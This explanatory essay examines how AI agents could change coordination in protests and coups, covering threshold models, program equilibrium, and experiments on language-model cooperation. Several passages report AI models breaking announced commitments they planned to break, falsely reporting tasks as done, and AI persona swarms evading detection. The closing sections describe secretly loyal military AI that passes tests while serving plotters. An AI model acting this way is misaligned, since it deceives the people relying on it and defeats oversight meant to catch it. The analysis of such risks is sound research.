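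In this model, an AI service can help the opposition more by making an attack easier or safer than by making private forecasts more accurate. Publishing a forecast is riskier for the opposition. It can enable a revolt against a regime that would otherwise have survived, but it can also save one that would otherwise have fallen, because readers of the same report may all conclude that nobody else will act.

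### Machines that play the same game

The calculation assumes that citizens reason perfectly about one another, but people do not. *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024) describes laboratory experiments in which human players knew exactly what an attack would pay. In theory, either a crisis or calm could result, but the players coordinated on a crisis only 12% of the time.

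Yang replaced the humans with software speculators that used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. For every signal it might receive, each program keeps one estimate of the profit from attacking and another of the profit from not attacking. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks at random, which it does less often as training continues. After each round, it adjusts the estimate for the action it chose towards the profit it actually made. The programs start with no information about the rules, the payoffs or the number of other players. Yang ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the game because chance affects what the programs learn.

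The programs could learn to attack together even without any information about the state of the economy. When they received private signals, they used cutoffs, as theory predicts, but often the wrong ones. With inaccurate signals, they attacked less than theory predicts but more than humans, who became very cautious. With accurate signals, they could attack too readily and lose money on average. Overall, more accurate private signals made them attack less.

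Public signals made the programs more cautious on average, but their cutoffs varied more from one session to the next, so crises became rarer and harder to predict. Human players in earlier experiments, by contrast, attacked more readily and more predictably when information was public. The programs could also learn to coordinate on news that had nothing to do with the economy. In a revolt, this would mean that a meaningless event could set off an attack if enough agents had learned to treat it as a signal.

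Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, compared Q-learning programs with language models, which reason about a situation they have read about. Both had to decide whether to withdraw their money early from an investment fund. Early withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which falls on the investors who wait. If n out of N investors leave early, and λ is the extra amount the fund must sell to raise each dollar, each investor who waits gets only a fraction

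(N − n(1 + λ)) / (N − n)

of what they would have received if nobody had left. With 100 investors, 30 early withdrawals and λ = 0.5, that is about 79%. As in the game with a known regime strength, there is a range of economic conditions in which everyone leaving and everyone staying are both equilibria.

In the Q-learning version, 30 programs chose at the same time. When they could observe economic conditions, they settled on a single outcome even where theory allows two. They were much more likely to run from a bond fund, which might pay nothing, than from a share fund, even under the same conditions. The theory treats the two funds alike because only the average return matters, but a program that learns from experience can learn to run after a few total losses.

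The type of fund did not change how the language models behaved. When selling assets early was not too costly, they rarely withdrew unless economic conditions were so bad that withdrawing was efficient, and so they did better than the Q-learning programs. When selling early was very costly, they failed to coordinate in part of the middle range of economic conditions, with some withdrawing and others staying. Prompting them to reason usually made runs less likely but made their behaviour vary more from round to round.

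However, language models do not always avoid runs, and most of the banks in Fu and colleagues' experiment failed. The two experiments differed in their rules and in what the agents knew, and today's models are more capable than those Anand and colleagues tested. None of these agents faced prison or acted for a frightened person who did. But whether they ran or stayed depended partly on how they had learned to decide, so two populations of agents with the same information and payoffs could have different tipping points.

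## Can software agents make commitments that others rely on?

The noon march of 80 works only if everyone keeps their word. The calculation in which binding promises let citizens bring down much stronger regimes depends on the same condition. A citizen who doubts that the other signers will march has no more reason to march than before, so the argument holds only if an agent can show a stranger what it or its owner will do.

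### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists usually study such promises with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who meet only once will both defect. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because each player would still score higher by breaking the promise.

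In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz asked what would happen if the players submitted programs to choose for them, and each program could read the other's code before acting. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) summarises his proposal, in which both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and the players cooperate in a single meeting without having to trust each other.

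This solution is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program will make the other defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, warn that a population of such programs would split into incompatible cliques. If half the marchers had updated their app that morning, their agents would refuse to cooperate with the other half's, even though everyone wanted the same march.

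### Proof instead of copying

Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. As long as its rules of proof never prove anything false, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 settles which one occurs. If a system of arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P.

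Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of P, each FairBot could find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if their programmers wrote them in different languages.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everybody, even though it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

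A program can also run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer favour this approach in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* because it responds the same way to programs that behave the same. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so Oesterheld's version has a small chance at each step of cooperating without simulating the other program. If that chance is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average.

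Real programs cannot search for proofs forever, so *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) limits the length of the proofs and checks the results by computer. Two copies of a program like FairBot still cooperate if the limit is high enough. But some pairings remain unresolved, because proving that another program's search will fail may take longer than the search itself.

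### When the code is hidden or false

People will rarely be able to read all the code of one another's agents. Duclaux and colleagues tested eight simple programs that received partial information about their opponents, on a transparency scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with.

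In one set of tests, programs required 80% confidence to cooperate. They defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. These were toy programs rather than language models, but the results suggest that slightly better tools for inspecting agents could suddenly increase cooperation.

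Duclaux and colleagues also prove that transparency is useless if players can cheat undetected. If each player can replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the only stable outcomes (leaving aside random strategies) are those of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. A police informer could likewise publish a loyal conspirator's code and run something else. Testing the agent beforehand would help only if the agent could not tell the test from the real event.

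Today's agents are hard to inspect even when nobody is cheating, because their behaviour comes from a huge set of learned numbers rather than readable rules. The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that advanced systems may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. An agent could rebuild itself to be readable, but it might secretly change something in its surroundings first. A third party with far more computing power could inspect the agents and vouch for them, though the essay suggests that the benefits would probably not justify the resources required. Under a dictatorship, the secret police would also have strong reason to seize or infiltrate such an inspector.

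An easier option is to have a much simpler program carry out the promised action. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, mentions subordinate agents bound to instructions that others can audit. An instruction such as "pay $50 into the strike fund if 39 others do" is far easier to check than the agent that negotiated it.

The center also warns about delays between making a commitment and checking the other side's. Two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource before learning that the other had done the same. Opposition parties could make this mistake when their agents divide up seats in a transitional government. Faster commitments make the mistake more likely unless checking becomes faster too.

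### What language models do with promises

Language models can often tell what a program will do by reading it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84% when the researchers also scrambled all the other names. Strategies that used chance were harder to predict.

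Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against one another over repeated rounds. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round, and in later rounds the agents relied more on what had already happened. People planning a single march have no earlier rounds to learn from. In simulated competition over the repeated dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of agents told to deceive when it helped.

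The strategies can also be written in plain language. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), one player can split a sum of money with a recipient or keep it all. A language model makes the choice by reading the recipient's written strategy and then applying the player's own. Of nine strategies, the best was to share only with recipients who would share in return. Always sharing came second to last, and always keeping the money came last.

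Glass reports that in an earlier tournament between ordinary programs, attempts to analyse opponents' code failed so badly that the top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly. A language model handles different wordings better, but it can misread a strategy. With Glass's payoffs, players lost about five times as much by missing out on a share as by giving one, so they had a strong reason to make their intentions easy to read. But a single model interpreted every strategy in the main tournament, while rival groups would probably each want to use their own.

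Enforcement makes a large difference to whether agents cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In single-round games, the newer models defected almost every time. Without any mechanism, the agents achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. When they could propose and vote on contracts that required payments depending on what each player did, they achieved about 80%. They achieved about 70% when they could instead delegate their moves to a mediator that followed a plan published in advance. The agents could trust these arrangements because the experiment carried them out automatically.

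Without enforcement, an agent's commitments can be very unreliable. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents announce what they would do and then choose freely. The agents broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. Llama-4-Maverick broke the most, in a game about a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort any player made, but 62% in a game where one player had to give up some reward to benefit the rest. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the agents had usually planned to break them from the start.

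Some models also treated announcements as binding while others ignored them, so mixed groups had lasting winners and losers. Vague offers had even less influence. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents represented employees who had to decide who would take which job. Of 180 agents, 31 offered the other side a favour, but the other agent cited the offer as a reason for agreeing in only one case.

### How many signers have to turn up

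If people want to march when they expect enough others to join them, software agents only have to convince them that enough others will. The agents need to make commitments as strong as those required for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if people would rather let others take the risk.

Suppose the agents in the example population bind 80 people to march, but most of them back out. If 60 back out, the remaining 20 are just enough to reach the tipping point, and turnout climbs back to 80. If 61 back out, turnout collapses to two.

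The same numbers apply to expected turnout. If everyone expects 20 signers to appear, the 30 people with thresholds of 20% or less will come, which is more than expected. If everyone expects 19, only nine will come.

Repression leaves much less room for broken promises. The table shows the probability that enough of the 80 signers appear for turnout to reach or stay at 80, if each independently has a 90% chance of keeping the promise.

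| Rise in thresholds from repression | Signers who must appear | Chance that enough appear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 10 points | 40 | Almost 100% |
| 20 points | 50 | Almost 100% |
| 30 points | 70 | 83% |
| 40 points | 80 | 0.02% |

The promises are therefore least reliable after severe repression, when opponents need them most. It is also optimistic to assume that each signer decides independently whether to stay home, since a closed bridge or a rumour about snipers would keep many of them home at once.

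### What an agent can do without its owner

An agent on a phone cannot ensure that its owner joins a protest, so the most it can honestly report is that its owner has said they will march. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) makes it a rule that agents can promise only their own behaviour, and warns that agents are unreliable when they pass on promises that depend on somebody else.

Even this may be optimistic. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that an agent cannot keep, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it. When four small open models had no tools and no information about their limits, 46% of their responses to requests that invited such promises either promised something impossible or falsely reported it as done. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4% of cases. Some of the promises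 required another person to do the work, such as "a colleague will call you back".

An agent can commit more credibly to things it can do alone.

| Act | Can the agent complete it alone? | Who can still prevent or reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay into a strike fund | Yes, if it controls the money | A bank or government that freezes the account |
| Withdraw a deposit | Yes, if it has access to the account | A bank that limits withdrawals |
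| Stop processing arrest warrants | Yes, if processing them is its job | An official who restarts or replaces it |
| Strike at a factory | No | Each worker |
| March to the palace | No | Each marcher |

Agents could carry out any of the first three acts together within a second, so nobody would have to go first. A program could hold 80 people's contributions and release them only once all 80 had arrived. If officials came to depend on agents for routine work, a strike by those agents could also stop part of the government without anyone protesting in the street. But the officials would still control the machines and could switch to agents that had not committed to the strike.

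Actions that agents complete on their own might also encourage people to protest. A fund that paid lawyers and replaced lost wages would make marching less costly and so lower people's thresholds for joining, even if nobody had promised to attend.

Owners can also change their minds. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) argues that the right to release an agent from a promise should depend on a person's standing in relation to it, not on their rank. If the other marchers have that standing, an owner could not cancel alone. Software can enforce that rule for money it already holds, but an owner who has promised to march can switch off the phone. An agent that refused to let its owner cancel would be more reliable to the other marchers but less under its owner's control.

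### Promises the police can read

Agents that make their intentions easy to read are easier to cooperate with but also easier to inform on. A police officer who joins the scheme may learn who is willing to march and how many others each person would need to join them, and could then arrest the boldest first.

Encryption might hide each person's condition until enough people had signed. But the conspirators would still need to know whether the signers were real, and a government could make it a crime just to install the program.

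Fining people who break a promise to attend requires a record of who attended, perhaps from the location of each phone, and a prosecutor could use that record as evidence. The government can also impose a larger penalty than the conspirators can. A person who would lose $100 for staying home and their job for attending will probably stay home.

### Forged crowds

A commitment program that cannot distinguish people from machines may count marchers who do not exist. In the example population, after repression has raised every nonzero threshold by 50 points, no group larger than the two regular protesters can agree to march. If the police then add ten fake signers who promise to march unconditionally, the program counts 90 participants. That satisfies even the people who need a turnout of 90, so the program commits all 80 real opponents to march.

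If everyone keeps their promise, 80 people arrive in the square, though some of them expected 90. Only 60 are willing to return the next day, then nine, then two. The police have used ten fake accounts to identify nearly everyone who opposes the government.

Forgery can also help the opposition. With the original thresholds, a false report that 20 people were protesting, when only two were, would bring 30 real people out. Turnout would then grow to 80 without further false reports. A government could try to stop this by forging evidence that the square was empty.

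*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how one operator could run thousands of AI personas that enter different communities and appear to agree independently. Older detection systems look for accounts that post similar messages at similar times. AI personas could evade these systems by varying their language, habits and schedules. They could also test messages continuously and stay in a community for months, and some might mobilise people at the edges of social networks, where protests often begin.

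Much of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues cite fabricated news outlets and AI-generated deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan and India, but these are not examples of swarms choosing their own political goals. They expect human operators to keep steering swarms in the near term, with the agents making limited adjustments. They note that field experiments on online manipulation have found modest changes in attitudes, if any. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. AI could remove some of that campaign's limits, such as its dependence on human labour and blunt messages, but its lack of measurable effect is a reason not to treat a large number of fake accounts as proof of influence.

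Fake signers can disrupt a march by changing how many people citizens expect to see there, without changing anyone's political opinions. Suspicion alone might be enough. If citizens see 80 names, believe half are fake and expect half of the real signers to stay home, they expect 20 marchers, which is just enough for the march to go ahead. A little more suspicion would make it collapse. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may even welcome exposure, since people who learn about fake accounts may start to distrust real ones.

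The obvious defence is proof of personhood, evidence that each account belongs to a different human. Schroeder and colleagues support stronger online identity verification, but warn that millions of people lack formal identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts.

Under a dictatorship, the defence also conflicts with the need for anonymity. Somebody has to check that each person registers only once, and the government that the marchers want to remove is often the only organisation with a complete list of citizens. Cryptography can let people prove that they are on a list without revealing which entry is theirs, but it cannot stop whoever keeps the list from adding fake people. Dissidents could avoid relying on the government's records by vouching for people they know personally, but the group could then grow only as fast as people came to trust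 one another, and one informer could expose everyone who had vouched for them.

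## Does speed favour plotters or defenders in a coup?

Dissidents who admit only people they know personally build a movement slowly. Army officers already know each other from training, and they know who commands which unit. A few dozen of them may be able to remove a ruler even when a million marchers could not.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh defines a coup attempt as an explicit action by part of a state's military, police or security forces to overthrow the government. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) quotes this definition and Singh's test of success, which is that a substantively different government replaces the old one for at least a week. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh said there were about ten coup attempts a year during the Cold War, and about half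 succeeded.

A few people's decisions, made within hours, can settle a coup. If faster coordination matters anywhere in politics, it should matter here.

### Backing the winner

Scholars have usually described a coup either as a battle, won by the stronger or better-prepared side, or as a kind of election among officers, won by the side that more of them agree with. Singh instead thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

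Singh spent hundreds of hours interviewing people from both sides of coups in Ghana. Orbach (2017) recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers said their own political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They felt responsible for their soldiers and wanted to end up on the winning side. They also dreaded a civil war like Spain's, which began with a coup that neither succeeded quickly nor collapsed.

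A small game shows how this fear can override an officer's politics. Two officers command the only two units in a capital, and each must back either the government or a coup. If both back the same side, an officer gets 2 points if it is the side that officer prefers and 1 if it is not. If they split, each loses L. An officer who prefers the government will nevertheless back the coup if the chance that the other officer backs it is above

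(2 + L) / (3 + 2L).

If the officer loses nothing in a split, this figure is 67%. If the officer loses 5 points, because the units would fight, it falls to 54%. For an officer who prefers the coup, the same change raises the figure from 33% to 46%. The worse a fight would be, the closer both figures come to 50%, and the less it matters which side the officer prefers.

This also helps explain why coups usually involve so few deaths. Once officers can see who will win, the losing side has little reason to fight.

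Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh dismisses ideology too quickly. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both conspirators and loyalists assumed that the soldiers would never follow a coup while Hitler was alive. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers leading more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed to be leaning their way. The emperor, whom the rebels regarded as divine, then ordered the army to put down the revolt, and after that nobody important could support it. Both cases still fit a coordination game, because each officer was predicting what the others would do, but shared beliefs about Hitler and the emperor determined those predictions.

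### A steep response curve

Richard Ngo, whose essay on revolts was discussed earlier, combines Singh's account with threshold models. Because officers badly want to be on the winning side, the response curve for a coup should be very steep in the middle, with stable equilibria only near the two ends. The army of 100 officers in the following example has such a curve.

| Share of officers who must have joined | Officers | Total willing to join at that level |
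|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 20 | 30 |
| 50% | 40 | 70 |
| 60% | 20 | 90 |
| Never join | 10 | 90 |

If 49 officers have joined, only 30 are willing to stay, and once the others leave, only the ten original plotters remain. If 50 have joined, the number rises to 70 and then to 90.

Marchers in a square can see roughly how many they are, but an officer in a barracks at night has to guess who has joined a coup. If the ten plotters convince the other officers that 50 have joined, 70 will actually join, making the false claim true. Singh calls this "making a fact". Even officers who doubt the claim can be swayed by it if they expect their colleagues to believe it.

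Each side therefore tries to make its own victory common knowledge. Historically, this made radio and television stations more important than their military value would suggest. Defenders can use them too. In 1981 King Juan Carlos of Spain appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that this broadcast defeated it.

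A few broadcast channels are better than millions of private ones at letting people know what others have heard. Voters, for example, learned more about one another from the Dole campaign's commercials than from its telephone calls. Singh said that Twitter is very good at spreading information but "spreads it privately", and that social media would matter more as it came to resemble broadcasting. Ngo expects radio to stay important in coups in developing countries, even where most people get their news elsewhere.

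### Ghana in 1978 and Moscow in 1991

By 1978 almost all of Ghana's senior officers wanted to remove the military ruler, General Acheampong. According to Singh, they could not confirm this with one another, because a meeting of all of them without Acheampong would have looked like a plot. Acheampong then sent a general a letter criticising the command structure. The general used the letter as a reason to call a series of meetings, which ended with a bloodless coup in Acheampong's office.

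These officers had enough force and support but lacked an innocent reason to meet. A private way of making conditional promises might have let them coordinate without meeting. But Acheampong would then have had good reason to place an informer among the signers.

In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters started with nearly every advantage. They included most of the senior members of the Soviet government and had far more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. Yeltsin reached the Russian parliament building and denounced the coup from there, while allies spread word that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. Much of this was misinformation, according to Orbach, but the plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey. They called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup soon collapsed.

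A theory of coups as battles does not easily explain Moscow, where the stronger side lost. Other cases are harder to explain with Singh's theory. In her Strategy Bridge review, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz discusses a 1967 attempt in Ghana in which the plotters gained control of the messages reaching the army, but mid-level officers loyal to the government still arrested them. She also suggests that plotters may be able to send a convincing message only because a regime has already lost its legitimacy, in which case the message is not the underlying cause. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, so some of the findings may apply only to that country's army.

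### Why generals succeed more often

Singh counted 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded, and found that the chance of success rises with the rank of the leaders. Singh attributes this to generals being able to use their connections and authority to make a coup look finished before it has begun, while captains have to use force and hope others follow.

A later dataset shows how large the gap is. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) covers 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and divides plotters by political position rather than rank alone. Elite officers belong to the political leadership, for example as defence minister, chief of staff or a member of a ruling junta. Combat officers are political outsiders, usually of middle or low rank. The numbers of successes below are calculated from the published rates.

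| Leaders of the attempt | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |

This gap fits Singh's theory but does not prove it. Generals also command more soldiers, which could help explain the gap on the battle account, and they may be better at judging when an attempt is hopeless. If junior officers attempt coups against worse odds, they will fail more often even if they coordinate just as well.

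Albrecht and colleagues found that, in authoritarian countries, a combat officers' coup roughly doubled the likelihood of a transition to democracy in the same year or the next two, while an elite coup had no significant effect. Both kinds of coup made it much more likely that one authoritarian regime would replace another. A general who already belongs to the ruling group often wants to preserve it, while a colonel from outside the group has to bring in new people.

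If AI agents let colonels sound one another out about a coup as easily as generals already can, more coups might change the regime rather than only its leader. Such coups would still often lead to another dictatorship, and the ruler's AI agents would also be looking for these colonels.

### Faster news and faster obedience

Plotters in Turkey seized the state broadcaster in July 2016 and announced that they had taken power. Within hours, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan responded on another television channel, speaking through a phone held up to the camera. Crowds surrounded the tanks, the main opposition parties condemned the coup, and it failed. Orbach concludes that it is extremely hard to make a coup look finished with a single broadcast because a modern country has so many channels.

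Whether faster communication protects a government depends on what it speeds up. Officers might hear a denial sooner, but they might also commit their units sooner after hearing the original claim. Suppose the ten plotters in the example army announce at midnight that half the officers have joined, and everyone believes them until a convincing denial arrives.

| | Officers commit after | Denial arrives after | What happens |
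|---|---|---|---|
| One state broadcaster | 1 hour | 2 hours | 70 officers join before the denial, and the coup wins |
| Phones and many channels | 1 hour | 10 minutes | The ten plotters stand alone |
| Phones and automated units | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 70 units join before the denial, and the coup wins |

Faster news helps defenders as long as officers take time to act on it. Once units can act before anyone can check a claim, the advantage returns to whoever speaks first. Forged videos could increase that advantage, since officers might no longer trust a denial even when it came in time.

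An early warning can also help the plotters. Jerry Rawlings began his successful coup in Ghana with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers. According to Singh, the government helped him by broadcasting warnings about him and pleas not to cooperate, which showed every soldier that the government was frightened. An automated alarm that alerted the whole army to every suspected plot could have the same effect within seconds.

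Conditional commitments also don't clearly favour either side. In the example army, 90 officers would sign a promise to join the coup if enough others did. Because most officers want to be with the majority, 90 would also sign a similar promise to defend the government. Either agreement would hold if everyone willing to sign it did, so the outcome may depend on which one officers hear about first. In the noon march, by contrast, the software could find a larger group than the one already in the street, and the government had no matching list of its own.

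The historical record does not show clearly whether speed favours plotters or defenders. On the Media cited research by Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell that found roughly 12 coup attempts a year in the 1960s and at most three a year by 2016, with plotters now generally more successful than in the past. The higher success rate might suggest that phones and social media have not mainly helped defenders. But the rate could also have risen because plotters who expected weak attempts to fail did not try. The end of the Cold War also changed plotters' incentives, as superpowers stopped encouraging coups and foreign donors became more likely to cut off aid after one.

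### South Korea's six hours

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. A military decree banned political activity, including the work of parliament, and put the media under military control. Because Yoon was already president, this was an attempted executive coup, in which a leader tries to escape the legal limits on their own office, rather than an attempt by officers to replace the government.

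Television and the internet kept working. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed an appeal for people to come to parliament and filmed himself climbing over its fence. Thousands of citizens gathered outside while soldiers broke into the building. By about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 lawmakers had got in, and they voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law, as the constitution allowed a majority to do. The soldiers withdrew, and Yoon gave in at about 4:30.

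Fast news clearly helped the defenders. The vote may have helped even more, because it made parliament's rejection of the order common knowledge. Before the 1 a.m. vote, a soldier might have wondered whether the order was lawful and whether other soldiers would obey it. Trade unions put further pressure on the president's supporters by threatening a general strike.

But the defenders needed two and a half hours to get a majority of lawmakers into one room, and they succeeded partly because many soldiers moved slowly and avoided hurting people. One commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber. Yoon denied this, and the soldiers never did it. If obedient machines had sealed the building at 10:31, the livestreams would have reached just as many people, but the vote would not have happened.

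### What a protest tells the army

Officers also learn from protests. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, model citizens deciding whether to protest and members of the elite deciding whether to attempt a coup against the same leader. A protest pools citizens' separate information into a public signal, so each member of the elite learns that the leader is unpopular and that the others have learned it too. Because they also use the protest to predict one another's actions, they react more strongly than its information about the leader alone would justify. The model implies that protests help the elite coordinate more where the media are free.

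Singh also argues that the revolutions that toppled Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt in 2011 were coups as well as mass protests, since the military pushed out a leader whom the crowds wanted gone.

Madagascar followed this pattern in 2025. Young people began protesting on 25 September over power and water cuts, and the security forces killed some of them. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed the cabinet, but the protests continued. On 11 October soldiers from the army unit CAPSAT urged other forces to refuse orders to shoot and joined the crowds in the centre of the capital. The next day the unit said it commanded the whole army. On 14 October, after Rajoelina had left the country, parliament voted to remove him and a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, announced that the military was taking power.

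The protest had lasted 16 days when the mutiny began, and the regime fell three days after the mutiny. This fits the idea that protest gradually informs officers, who then quickly turn against the regime. The officers also had a precedent from 2009, when CAPSAT supported the uprising that first brought Rajoelina to power. Singh argues that a successful coup makes the next one more likely, since officers expect their colleagues to remember that the last one worked. Burkina Faso, for example, had two successful coups in 2022.

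The protesters forced out Rajoelina, but the colonel became president, and leaders of the youth movement soon complained that nobody had consulted them about the new prime minister. Earlier research by Koehler and Albrecht found that coups following popular uprisings are less likely to lead to democracy than other coups. If agents made it easier to organise mass protests, the main beneficiaries might be officers waiting for a signal to act.

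Crowds can also come out to support the ruler, as they did in Turkey. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* (Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, 2021) presents a model in which free media both endanger and protect a dictator, because informed citizens may protest against a bad ruler but may also protest to restore one whom plotters have removed. A dictator may therefore want citizens to be better informed if he fears a coup more than a popular uprising.

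### When nobody needs persuading

In all these cases, the plotters needed others to cooperate or at least stand aside. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could end this dependence. Like Amodei, they think that people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has been an important check on power. They add that a general, an official or the head of an AI company could escape this check, even in an established democracy.

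They describe three dangers, each with its own safeguards.

| Danger | How it could help someone seize power | Main safeguards they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | Military or government systems follow a leader's orders even when these are illegal | Train systems to obey the law, and divide control so that nobody commands enough of them for a coup |
| Secret loyalty | Systems pass their tests but serve somebody outside the chain of command | Independent audits, protection against senior insiders, and several suppliers |
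| Exclusive access | A few people alone can use AI that outperforms experts in strategy, weapons design or hacking | Share capabilities with legislators, auditors and other companies, and supervise weapons research |

Any of these could turn automated forces against the government. Someone with exclusive access might instead take over such forces by hacking, or build new ones in secret. AI could also assist conventional coups and the gradual removal of checks on a president. Four months later, in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson emphasised this gradual route. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, but elected leaders have dismantled the limits on their own power in Venezuela and, more recently, to a large extent in Hungary.

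The example army shows how quickly a coup could stop being a coordination game. If machines replace 40 of its 100 officers, the same proportion from every group, and command the same units, six human plotters remain. If the machines obey them, 46 units move at once, which is enough to bring in the officers who join only after seeing 40% of units move. The total then grows to 58, 82 and 94. The plotters no longer have to deceive anyone, because they start above the tipping point.

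If the same 40 machines refuse illegal orders, no coup can last. Even if every officer at first believes that the plotters have won, only 54 units join. Officers who will join only if 60% of units do then withdraw, which leads others to withdraw, and the number falls to 42, then 18, then six. Automation could therefore make an army much easier or much harder to turn against its government, depending on whether the machines obey illegal orders.

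Military machines that do nothing during a coup may be almost as dangerous as disloyal ones. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that if 10% of an army's systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough to carry out a coup. Coups by human soldiers have succeeded with just a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

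A widely used AI adviser could serve plotters as a single radio station did before modern media made it obsolete. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than its rivals. Conspirators gain control of it and use it to tell all of them at once that the coup already has broad support. Each officer would get this advice privately, but would know that most colleagues were consulting the same system. With several independent advisers, an officer could at least notice that they disagreed.

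Davidson and colleagues acknowledge reasons this might not happen. All three dangers depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the first two also require governments and armies to deploy it widely. Armies are cautious about automation, and methods for detecting hidden loyalties may improve along with methods for hiding them. If several companies have similar systems, they can check one another. Davidson and colleagues reply that a war or an arms race could rush deployment, and that one company could pull far ahead once AI did most of its research.

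Another objection is that plotters who seize a capital may still be unable to run the country. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that eventually returned power to civilians because so much of society was dissatisfied. Strikes and quiet non-cooperation can defeat rulers even when no army opposes them. But this protection also depends on rulers needing people's work, and sufficiently capable AI could replace strikers as well as soldiers.

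The safeguards also have weaknesses. A system that must obey the law needs some way to decide what the law is when a president and a parliament disagree, as they did in Seoul. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. An already powerful leader might remove the safeguards first, although many would-be usurpers may be opportunists who would never try without the means at hand.

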